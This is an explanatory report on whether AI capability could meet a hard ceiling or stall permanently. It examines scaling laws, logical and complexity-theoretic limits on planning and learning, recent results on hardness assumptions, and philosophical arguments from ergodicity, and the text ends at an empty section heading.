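# Could AI research stall permanently? The arguments and evidence for a hard ceiling on machine capability

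## What a permanent stall and a hard ceiling would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a text, writing a program or planning a route. Most current systems are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions. Developers train them by adjusting their internal numbers on vast amounts of text, images and practice problems until the outputs improve. These systems have become much more capable since about 2012. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes how experts disagree about what comes next. Some expect present training techniques to level off, or shortages of data and energy to hold progress back. Others expect progress to speed up as AI takes over part of AI research.

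Behind the disagreement lie several different claims about limits, and people who argue for one of them often present evidence for another.

### Four claims about limits

A slowdown means that progress continues at a lower rate. A ceiling on a method is a level of capability that one way of building AI cannot pass, though another might. A hard ceiling is a level that no machine can pass, whatever the method, budget or time available. A permanent stall means that capability stops rising and never starts again. The cause could be a law of nature, a lack of money, a political ban or a catastrophe.

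Each claim can hold without the others. Suppose the best human planner scores 100 on a test of planning, the best machine scores 80, and the best machine score has been rising by 10 points a year.

- If the yearly gain drops to 5 points and stays there for good, there is a slowdown. No method has run out and the rise never ends.
- If neural networks cannot pass 90, but researchers switch to another design in time and the score keeps rising by 10 points a year without limit, there is a ceiling on a method.
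- If no machine of any design can pass 1,000, and every design could get that far, there is a hard ceiling. Machines would draw level with the best human planner in two years and would need another ninety to reach the ceiling. Only then would it cause a stall.
- If governments forbid all further training next year and the ban holds for ever, the score stops at 90, although known methods could have taken it higher. That is a permanent stall with no ceiling of any kind.

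Few people doubt that some hard ceiling exists, and the dispute is mostly about its height. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, observes that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that favours the other side, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Particular methods may have ceilings well below that level. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of what another kind of algorithm could do with the same hardware. Ord also separates a ceiling on capability from a limit on how fast it rises. If every round of improvement takes some minimum time, capability can still rise indefinitely, but less abruptly.

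Forecasting exercises do not always distinguish between these claims. For the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) drew up four scenarios for 2030, one of them titled "Progress stalls". Its possible causes include weak returns from larger training runs, which would suggest a ceiling on a method, and a sharp fall in investment, which would not suggest any ceiling. The scenario also ends in 2030, so it leaves open whether the stall is permanent. Its historical parallel is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Physics did not impose that limit, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until its operators retired it in 2003. The parallel for "Progress slows" is the discovery of antibiotics, where researchers kept finding new drugs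 after the 1960s but at a lower rate. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has three trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off, and none in which it halts.

### Three abilities and a human comparison

Whether machines can exceed people depends on the task, so the question has to be about testable abilities. The abilities at issue are planning, weighing explanations and controlling resources.

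Planning is choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, uses nearly the same definition and attributes the difficulty of planning to the need to track what has already happened, avoid forbidden actions, and stay consistent as the problem grows. A typical test gives a starting position, a list of permitted actions and a goal, such as stacking blocks in a certain order. A program can check the proposed plan step by step, so the score does not depend on anyone's opinion.

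Weighing explanations means judging which of several accounts best fits the evidence. Testers can measure this with old cases that later evidence settled, such as a patient whose symptoms had three possible diagnoses. They withhold the answer, ask for a choice and a probability, and score both. The cases people most want help with usually have no agreed answer, which makes this ability harder to measure and to train. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a program can verify. Performance may level off where no such check exists, but that would be a ceiling on this training method.

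Controlling resources means gaining and directing money, equipment and people's work. A fair test would give a machine and a human rival the same starting sum and the same legal powers, then compare what each holds and has accomplished after a year. The legal powers must be equal because a machine that may not open a bank account will do badly whatever its skill.

Some tasks have a maximum score. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of checkers, for which researchers have found the perfect strategy. A program that follows it cannot improve, but no person can do better either. A machine can therefore reach the ceiling of a task and still outperform people who fall short of it.

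"Better than people" may mean better than an average person, the best expert or a large organisation, and these standards are far apart. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines "artificial general intelligence" as AI that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The report fixes the date because better tools make people more capable, which would otherwise keep raising the standard.

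In this report, "exceeding people" means outperforming the best human expert who has the same information and ordinary tools but no AI, unless otherwise stated. For the control of resources, the right comparison is usually with a large organisation, since companies and governments run most large projects. The choice of comparison can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that every individual AI system stopped at the level of a competent person. Genewein and colleagues argue that if computing power kept growing, developers could run millions of copies, which might divide up problems and together outdo any human organisation. The ceiling on each system would then not limit what the copies could achieve together. Nobody yet knows how widely this would work, because larger groups also spend more effort on coordination.

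By these standards, AI in December 2026 is better than the best experts at some kinds of work and worse than ordinary people at others. AI systems have settled open problems in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues also cite a 500,000-line software project that AI translated into another programming language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found in the core of the Linux operating system, along with draft repairs. On a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, models scored 93 percent in 2025, compared with 81 percent for human experts. But the best model that Stanford HAI lists for March 2026 read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time, while people manage about 90 percent, and robots succeeded at 12 percent of real household tasks. Genewein and colleagues judge that AI is still weak at learning continually from experience, handling very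 long tasks and planning robustly.

### The vocabulary of progress

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model. In the largest training runs, it has probably passed 10²⁶. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given capability requires. If a better method reaches last year's score with a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling the operations and tripling the efficiency increases it sixfold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

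A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's error to its size, data and training compute. A simple version with compute alone is

error = E + a × C⁻ᵇ

where C is training compute, a and b are positive constants that researchers estimate from the runs, and E is the error that remains however large C becomes. E is not a ceiling on intelligence. In a model that predicts text, it reflects the fact that nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. If b is 0.05, doubling the compute shrinks the rest of the error by about 3.4 percent, and halving it takes about a million times as much compute.

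Diminishing returns means each further gain takes more input than the last, as in this formula. Elasticity measures the steepness as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. In the example, one percent more compute cuts the reducible part of the error by about 0.05 percent, so the elasticity is −0.05.

Diminishing returns alone need not bring progress to a stop. Ord examines a common model of AI that helps to build its successors, in which A stands for capability and the speed of progress is

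dA/dt = k × Aʳ

with k a positive constant. The exponent r is an elasticity, because one percent more capability changes the speed of progress by about r percent. If r equals 1, capability grows exponentially, and if r is greater than 1 it grows faster than any exponential. If r is ½, returns diminish, and capability still rises without limit, roughly as the square of the elapsed time. For a plateau the equation needs something else, such as a second term that starts small and grows until it cancels the first. Anyone who infers a ceiling from diminishing returns has to show that something in the real world plays the part of that second term, and at what level it takes over.

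### What each kind of evidence can establish

To say that AI has a hard ceiling is to make a claim about every machine that anyone could build. For example, a single machine that plans better than the best human expert would refute the claim that no machine ever can, but even a thousand failed attempts to build one would not prove it.

Mathematical proofs have the widest reach, because a theorem about all computing procedures applies even to machines that nobody has invented yet. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that, in general, no system that reasons by computation and predicts with finite precision can determine how far ahead it can predict, and that making the system larger does not remove this limit. But a theorem constrains only the task it describes. Genewein and colleagues use chess as an example. Provably perfect play would need a search too large even for very advanced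 computers, yet programs play extremely well with approximate methods, and the strongest have long beaten every human player. A proof of a ceiling below human level would have to rule out good approximations too, and it would have to apply to machines but not to brains.

Philosophical arguments can also cover every machine, but they are no more certain than their weakest premise. Physical limits are better established, but they matter to the comparison with people only if someone can show where they lie relative to human ability. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason why the limit must be far beyond it.

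An experiment covers only the systems tested, under the conditions of the test. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) therefore concludes that the results it reviews are no evidence of what the next model cannot do, since developers have replaced almost every model in them. That is slightly too strict. If many generations of models in a row fail at the same task while improving at every related task, their failure is some evidence of a ceiling on the method they share, though only weak evidence about other methods. Observing AI systems at work in businesses is more realistic, but the outcome then depends on permissions and supervision as well as skill.

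A trend describes only the range that someone has measured. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that progress has so far continued past every predicted plateau, but that one could still come. The shape of a trend also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo rating, the usual measure of a player's strength. Ord points out that the same progress is exponential on a scale that uses the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A curve that seems to flatten may therefore reflect a real slowdown or only the choice of units, and a test on which models already score close to 100 percent cannot measure further gains.

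Forecasts from economic models depend on assumed elasticities and are only as good as those assumptions. Past halts in other technologies show that research can stop and how long such halts have lasted, though no two technologies face the same obstacles. Expert surveys measure informed belief, which is useful mainly where direct evidence is limited.

The claim that AI research will stall permanently is hardest to defend when the supposed cause is social. A shortage of money could stop research for a decade, but to stop it for good, the shortage would have to persist through every future budget in every country, and despite any cheaper methods that someone might find. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) considered the same problem for civilisation. He allowed that technology might level off permanently, for example under a stable world regime that blocked further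 change, but he thought a claim of permanent collapse needed to explain why nobody would ever rebuild. He also argued that the longer the period, the more likely something is to break the pattern, through either renewed progress or a deeper collapse.

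## Proofs from logic and computational complexity

Proofs that apply to every possible machine come mainly from logic and from computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Logicians have proved that no procedure can solve certain problems, and complexity theorists have proved that others can be solved only with an enormous amount of work.

A proof of a limit on machines shows that they are less capable than people only if the limit does not also apply to people, and it matters in practice only if it covers cases that actually come up. Many results establish only worst-case hardness, which means that some instances of a problem need infeasible amounts of computation. These results don't establish how hard typical instances are. Some theorems also depend on unproved assumptions, several of which turned out to be false in the autumn of 2026.

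### Gödel, Turing and the claim that people escape

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of deduction whose proofs a computer can check line by line. It is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its negation.

1. Gödel gave every formula and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs in S became statements about numbers, which S can express.
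2. He used this code to construct a statement G that is true exactly when S contains no proof of G.
3. Suppose S does contain a proof of G. Then S can also confirm that the proof exists, which yields the negation of G, so S is inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G, and G is true.

The argument shows only that G is true if S is consistent. S can prove this conditional itself, but it cannot prove its own consistency, because that would let it prove G.

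Alan Turing published a related result in 1937 about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to predict whether P stops when given its own text as input. D runs for ever if H predicts that P stops, and stops if H predicts that P runs for ever. When D is given its own text, H's prediction is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Turing's theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but engineers regularly use software to help prove that particular programs stop.

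The philosopher John Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), and the physicist Roger Penrose, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), argued that people escape this limit. Suppose a mathematician's reasoning amounts to some formal system F. She can construct the Gödel statement for F and see that it is true, but F cannot prove it. She can therefore do something F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. Since the argument works for any F, Lucas and Penrose concluded that no machine can match her.

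The standard reply is that she knows only that the statement is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To know that the statement is true, she would have to know that her own reasoning is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), describe this as a core objection to the argument and trace such objections back to Turing in 1950. The history of mathematics supports the objection. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on axioms he considered evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

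A defender of Penrose can answer that mathematicians correct such errors once someone points them out, and that the argument concerns the ideal reasoning left after correction. But no one has written down the formal system that matches this ideal reasoning, so no one can construct its Gödel statement or see that it is true. A machine can also do everything the mathematician does in the argument. If a programmer adds an axiom to F stating that F is consistent, the new system proves F's Gödel statement. The new system has a Gödel statement of its own, and so would the mathematician if her reasoning were a consistent formal system.

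### A theorem about trusted systems

Panigrahy and Sharan prove a result about AI systems that are both reliable and known to be reliable. They do not claim that people can outdo every machine. The result depends on three definitions.

- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It may abstain by answering "don't know".
- A group of people *trust* a system if all of them assume that it is accurate. The assumption may rest on a proof or on tests, and it may be mistaken.
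- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every instance of a task for which a person has a provably correct solution. One instance that a person can solve and the system never can is enough to disqualify it.

Their main theorem is that no program, whether a language model or something else, can have all three properties.

A program is well-behaved if it stops on every input. Let A be a system that examines programs and outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Assume for simplicity that A always finishes and gives the same output for the same program. The paper constructs what it calls the Gödel program, which runs A on the Gödel program's own text. If A outputs "well-behaved", the Gödel program loops forever. If A outputs anything else, the Gödel program stops at once.

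If A did output "well-behaved", the program would loop and the output would be false. An accurate A therefore never gives that output, so the program always stops and is well-behaved. Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can follow this reasoning and be sure of the answer, while A can only output "don't know".

The full proof drops the simplifying assumption. The Gödel program now takes two inputs, a program P and a complete record of a run of A on P. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict "well-behaved", the Gödel program runs P on the same two inputs and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise it stops immediately. If A is accurate, the Gödel program always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly found that P stops. But no genuine record of a run of A on the Gödel program itself can end in "well-behaved". Given itself and such a record as inputs, the Gödel program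 would have to produce its own output with "Not" in front of it, which is impossible. The same reasoning covers systems that use random numbers, since even a tiny chance of the verdict "well-behaved" would mean that such a record exists.

The result carries over to planning. Panigrahy and Sharan treat each state of a program's memory as a situation, each step of the computation as a move, and the stopped program as the goal. A plan then exists exactly when the program stops. So every accurate and trusted system whose output does not vary will output "don't know" on some planning problem, although a short proof shows that the goal cannot be reached. If the system always finishes, there is also a problem that has a plan, and a person can prove this but the system cannot. A version for finite networks shows that for any size T, there is a network of that size in which the system needs almost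 T steps to establish that no route leads from one point to another, while the length of the human proof does not depend on T.

The person succeeds by assuming that A is accurate, which A cannot safely assume about itself. If A did assume this, deduced that the Gödel program stops, and output "well-behaved", the program would loop and A would be wrong. The person's verdict does not affect what the program does. Another machine can have the same advantage. A second system B that assumes A is accurate can follow the same proof and give the right answer, because the program does not depend on B's output either. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a related remedy, in which developers train a new version of A to solve the old version's instance, but they point out that the new version then has a Gödel program of its own.

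The construction also works with the roles of human and machine exchanged. Suppose Anna never makes a false statement about programs and a computer can simulate her reasoning. A programmer can then write a program that simulates Anna considering that same program, loops if she declares it well-behaved, and otherwise stops. Anna has to abstain. A machine given the premise that Anna is accurate can prove that the program stops, and so can her colleague Bob. By the definition above, Anna therefore does not have human-level reasoning.

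If no computer can simulate Anna, the formal proof fails, because a procedure that consults her is no longer a program. A physical version of the argument still works, using a lamp that comes on after one minute unless Anna has predicted that it will. If Anna is never wrong, she cannot make that prediction, so the lamp comes on, and any person or machine that trusts her knows this beforehand. To turn the theorem into a limit on machines alone, someone would have to show separately that people can solve such problems about themselves.

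No current AI model is accurate in this sense, and neither is any person. A version of the result for systems that give probabilities partly allows for this. A system counts as calibrated if its stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. For any calibrated system that always finishes, one can construct a program that stops with a probability of at least 99 percent, but on which the system must always abstain. This result also doesn't apply to a system that is badly wrong about a few strange programs, and such a system could still be much better than people at everything else.

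Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results are worst-case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also speculate that self-referring cases may become more plausible as systems become general-purpose. People already face a mild form of the problem, for example when an economist's published forecast changes what investors do.

### The complexity of planning

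Complexity theory studies how much time and memory problems require, and its best-known result on planning does not involve self-reference. Suppose a planner describes the world by a list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a door is open or whether a parcel is in the van. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and changes some of the facts. With 20 facts there are 2²⁰ possible situations, or about a million, and a laptop can examine them all. With 300 facts there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰.

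A large number of situations does not by itself make a problem hard. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, and a child can sort one. To show that planning is hard in general, complexity theorists compare it with other problems by means of three classes:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³.
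- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into it. A fast method for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Tom Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that determining whether any plan reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete when the world is described by yes-or-no facts.

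One half of the proof shows that planning needs little memory. A planning problem with 300 true-or-false facts might require a plan of up to 2³⁰⁰ steps, far too many to store, but an algorithm can check whether a plan exists without writing it down. It tries every possible halfway situation in turn. For each one, it uses the same method to check whether the start leads to the halfway point and then, reusing the same memory, whether the halfway point leads to the goal. The checks nest about 300 levels deep, with a few hundred bits at each level, so the algorithm needs roughly 10 to 20 kilobytes of memory, though its running time is astronomical.

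The other half is that any computation with limited memory can be written as a planning problem. Each bit of the computer's memory becomes a fact, each step the computer can take becomes an action, and the goal is for the computer to stop with the answer "yes". Panigrahy and Sharan's translation from programs to plans uses the same idea. A planner that quickly solved every planning problem would therefore quickly solve every problem in PSPACE, including perfect play in many board games of limited length.

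This is probably a hard ceiling, but for people as well as machines. The theorem applies to any procedure that determines whether a plan exists, and no one has found a person who can do this reliably for arbitrary lists of 300 facts. The theorem also concerns only the worst cases. In the block-stacking puzzles that testers often use, a simple method always finds a plan: putting every misplaced block on the table, then building the required towers from the bottom up. Each misplaced block must move at least once in any plan, and this method moves it at most twice, so the plan is never more than twice as long as the shortest one. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. *On the Complexity of Blocks-World Planning* (Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau, 1992) proved that it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

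Some planning problems are infeasible only because their solutions are so long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 64 discs that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, which neither a person nor a computer could carry out in a lifetime, even though a short rule determines each move. Much of planning skill consists of exploiting this kind of structure, and Bylander's theorem does not limit how good a machine can become at it.

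Bylander's PSPACE-completeness result is unconditional, but it rules out a fast method only if P and PSPACE are different classes. Nearly all complexity theorists believe they are, but nobody has proved it.

Worst-case hardness does predict steeply diminishing returns for brute-force search. If each extra fact doubles the number of situations to search, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts. A developer who relied on exhaustive search alone would spend far more on hardware for small gains in planning ability. Better methods avoid most of the search, which is why planning programs can solve many problems with hundreds of facts.

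### Learning human-like behaviour from data

Iris van Rooij and colleagues, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), apply complexity theory to how developers build AI. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine with human-like abilities could exist in principle. But they claim that nobody can find such a machine by learning from data in any feasible amount of time.

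Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can use any learning method, including those not yet invented, and can draw as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She must produce a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves appropriately in new situations slightly more often than chance. They call this problem AI-by-Learning and prove that no method solves it in polynomial time unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP.

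The proof starts from another problem that is known to be hard. An algorithm receives examples from an unknown source and must determine whether some short program fits the source perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. A 2022 result by the complexity theorist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this problem is NP-hard for randomised methods. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, anyone could solve the problem by running her method on the examples and testing the resulting program on fresh ones. If the program beats chance, a perfect program exists, and if it does not, there is none. An efficient method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also efficiently solve a problem that most experts believe has no efficient solution.

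Michael Guerzhoy, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no efficient method can learn from *every* possible source of situations and behaviours. Dr Ingenia has to learn from only one source, human behaviour, which is highly structured. People in similar situations tend to act in similar ways, and complicated actions are made up of simpler ones. The sources that make the general problem hard are artificial, and nobody has shown that human behaviour resembles them. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the inductive biases of particular learning systems, meaning their built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others.

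The objection is convincing. If we replace situations with photographs and behaviours with the labels "cat" and "dog", the mathematical problem and its proof stay the same. It would follow that no efficient method can learn to tell cats from dogs even slightly better than chance. Neural networks have done this reliably for more than a decade, because photographs are not an arbitrary source.

Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody has identified the exact structure that makes human behaviour learnable, so its learnability is also unproved. But then experiment has to settle the question, and models that learn from human text already do far better than chance at a wide range of human tasks. Children acquire human behaviour from a few years of experience, which suggests that suitable biases make the problem manageable. Evolution supplied those biases, and the theorem does not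 rule out that developers will find equally good ones.

Even a fully repaired theorem would limit only one method, learning from examples of human behaviour. A machine can outperform people without imitating them, and the strongest programs for chess and Go learned largely by playing against themselves.

### Hardness assumptions after October 2026

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem depends on an unproved assumption about NP, as do many results about the limits of computation. Researchers usually adopt such an assumption because many able people have tried and failed to find a faster algorithm. In October and November 2026, AI systems settled several of the best-known assumptions of this kind.

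Two of these assumptions concerned problems that computers already solve fairly quickly. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to zero. A well-known algorithm takes about n² steps, and the assumption was that no algorithm could lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the corresponding exponent was 3. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, reports that Anthropic has obtained algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

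These margins are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the change from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps, even if the new algorithm has no extra overhead. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ entries for the change to halve the steps. The theoretical effect is larger. Gasarch counts 15 to 20 problems equivalent to 3SUM, and all now have slightly faster algorithms too. He suggests replacing the old assumption with a weaker one, that no algorithm for 3SUM has an exponent below 1.5, and jokes that it will last until an AI system reaches 1.499999.

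The Exponential Time Hypothesis fell in the same month. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing "true" or "false" for each of n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero, so that better methods could reduce the exponent by a constant factor and no further. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by Gasarch's co-author Lance Fortnow, gives the new running time as roughly

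2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

where O(…) stands for "at most a constant times". The exponent still increases with n, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. A stronger version of the hypothesis, for conditions with more variables, is false as well.

The refutation of ETH is secure. OpenAI published a version for the proof checker Lean, with a slightly weaker bound, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Cook, in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary 18-page proof, using ChatGPT extensively.

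For practical purposes, nothing has changed yet. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large. Fortnow also notes that the algorithm brings no improvement for other famous problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

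Researchers had used the hypothesis to derive many other limits. One concerned the clique problem, which is to find a large group in a network whose members are all directly connected. If the hypothesis had been true, every algorithm for this problem would have needed a number of steps exponential in the size of the network. Fortnow stresses that the failure of the hypothesis does not make such limits false, but it does leave them without a proof. Anyone who had cited them as permanent limits on machines would now have to withdraw the claim or find another argument.

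By contrast, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October, again with a version for Lean. This matters for the reply that a machine need not solve a problem perfectly if it can find a good approximation. According to Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the conjecture implies that for a range of optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to guarantee even a slightly better approximation than one standard technique provides. The maximum cut problem, for example, is to divide the points of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always finds a division with at least 87.8 percent of the greatest possible number of links. It is now a theorem that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

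Complexity theory can rule out good approximations as well as exact solutions. But this limit is on what an algorithm can guarantee for every network, and algorithms often do much better on the networks people actually want to divide. The theorem also does not show that people could beat 87.8 percent on the networks where a machine cannot.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a limit on computing the permanent, without relying on unproven assumptions. The permanent is calculated from a square table of numbers by adding up a very large number of products. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute it in a polynomial number of steps. This is the algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP are different, and Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), writes that researchers have regarded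 it as a warm-up for that claim since the late 1970s. It does not settle whether P and NP are different, because ordinary programs can also perform other operations, such as inspecting the individual digits of a number and choosing their next step accordingly.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to *Quanta Magazine* in *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. The case for P ≠ NP is stronger than the case for the assumptions that failed. Gasarch wrote two years earlier that for 3SUM, shortest paths and the Exponential Time Hypothesis he could offer only failed attempts and his own opinion. For P ≠ NP he added that a fast algorithm for a single NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which he finds hard to believe. A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm that general planning is infeasible in the worst case. It would not quite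 complete van Rooij and colleagues' argument, which also needs NP-complete problems to be hard for randomised algorithms, and it would not answer Guerzhoy's objection. If P turned out to equal NP, and the algorithms were practical, machines could solve many problems that neither they nor people can solve now.

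## Philosophical arguments that human thought cannot be modelled

Complexity theory leaves open whether a machine could learn to think as people do. Some philosophers argue that none ever will, because nobody can describe human thought in a form that a computer could run. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith made the most detailed case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the book against its critics. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

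1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages from the past are no reliable guide to what a particular system will do next.
3. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so nobody can obtain an adequate model of human intelligence.
4. Computers only run mathematical models.
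5. Therefore no computer will ever have general human intelligence.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists seven features that the book attributes to complex systems. The parts and boundaries of such a system change, different kinds of parts interact in different ways, and several physical forces act at once. Energy flows in from outside, behaviour depends on context, small differences can grow into large ones, and the system is non-ergodic. The weather and the stock market are standard examples. Complex systems contrast with what the book calls logic systems, such as simple engineered devices, whose behaviour people can predict from equations.

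If the argument is right, faster computers would not help, because the limit is on which models people can obtain, not on how quickly a machine can run them.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at every possible case at once. In an idealised bottle of water at rest, each molecule eventually spends equal time in every part of the bottle. Tracking one molecule for a very long time therefore gives the same picture as a snapshot of all of them. In symbols, for a quantity X measured at T successive moments,

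(X₁ + X₂ + … + X_T) / T → E[X] as T grows

The left side is the average over time in a single history, and E[X] is the average over all possible histories. In a non-ergodic process, the time average either differs from E[X] or does not converge.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly bets everything on a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6.

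- The average factor across all players is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, a gain of 5 percent a round.
- A single player's long-run factor is √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949, a loss of about 5 percent a round.

Suppose many players each start with $100 and play 100 rounds. Their final wealth averages about $13,150, but a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends with 52 cents. Around 86 percent of players lose money, and a few very lucky ones pull up the average. Advice to a single player based on that average would therefore be ruinous.

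The example shows that an average can mislead, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes can't be modelled mathematically, since the calculation above models the gamble completely. Changes in the logarithm of wealth are even ergodic, averaging −0.053 a round whether one follows a single player or all of them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this gamble has a regular pattern but deny that real complex systems do. Premise 3 therefore needs support other than non-ergodicity, such as evidence that human behaviour has too few recurring patterns for any model to use.

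### From ergodicity to distribution shift

The argument applies to AI because of how models are trained. If a model's average error on a large set of training examples is small, statistical theory can guarantee a small error on new cases, but only if the new cases come from the same distribution, so that the same kinds of situation turn up equally often. When the distribution changes, which is called distribution shift, the guarantee no longer holds. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample of the past can represent, and so a low training error cannot guarantee a low error in the future.

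A model can still work without the missing guarantee, and non-ergodicity does not always cause a harmful shift. For example, a bag might hold two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that does so 10 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because half of all tosses across both coins are heads, but any single sequence settles at either 90 or 10 percent. Yet a simple program that counts heads in ten tosses will misidentify the coin less than once in a thousand attempts. A system that adapts to the sequence it observes can cope with this kind of non-ergodicity.

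People face distribution shift too, since a person's experience is also a limited sample of the past. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to a new situation without preparation, and this ability is what they mean by intelligence.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion. Most investors fail to beat the market. If coping means doing as well as someone with accurate models of these systems, people fail to do it. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, nothing in the argument prevents a computer from doing the same. Simon adds that computer models, though flawed, are the best tools people have for dealing with hurricanes.

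### Universal computation and three answers to it

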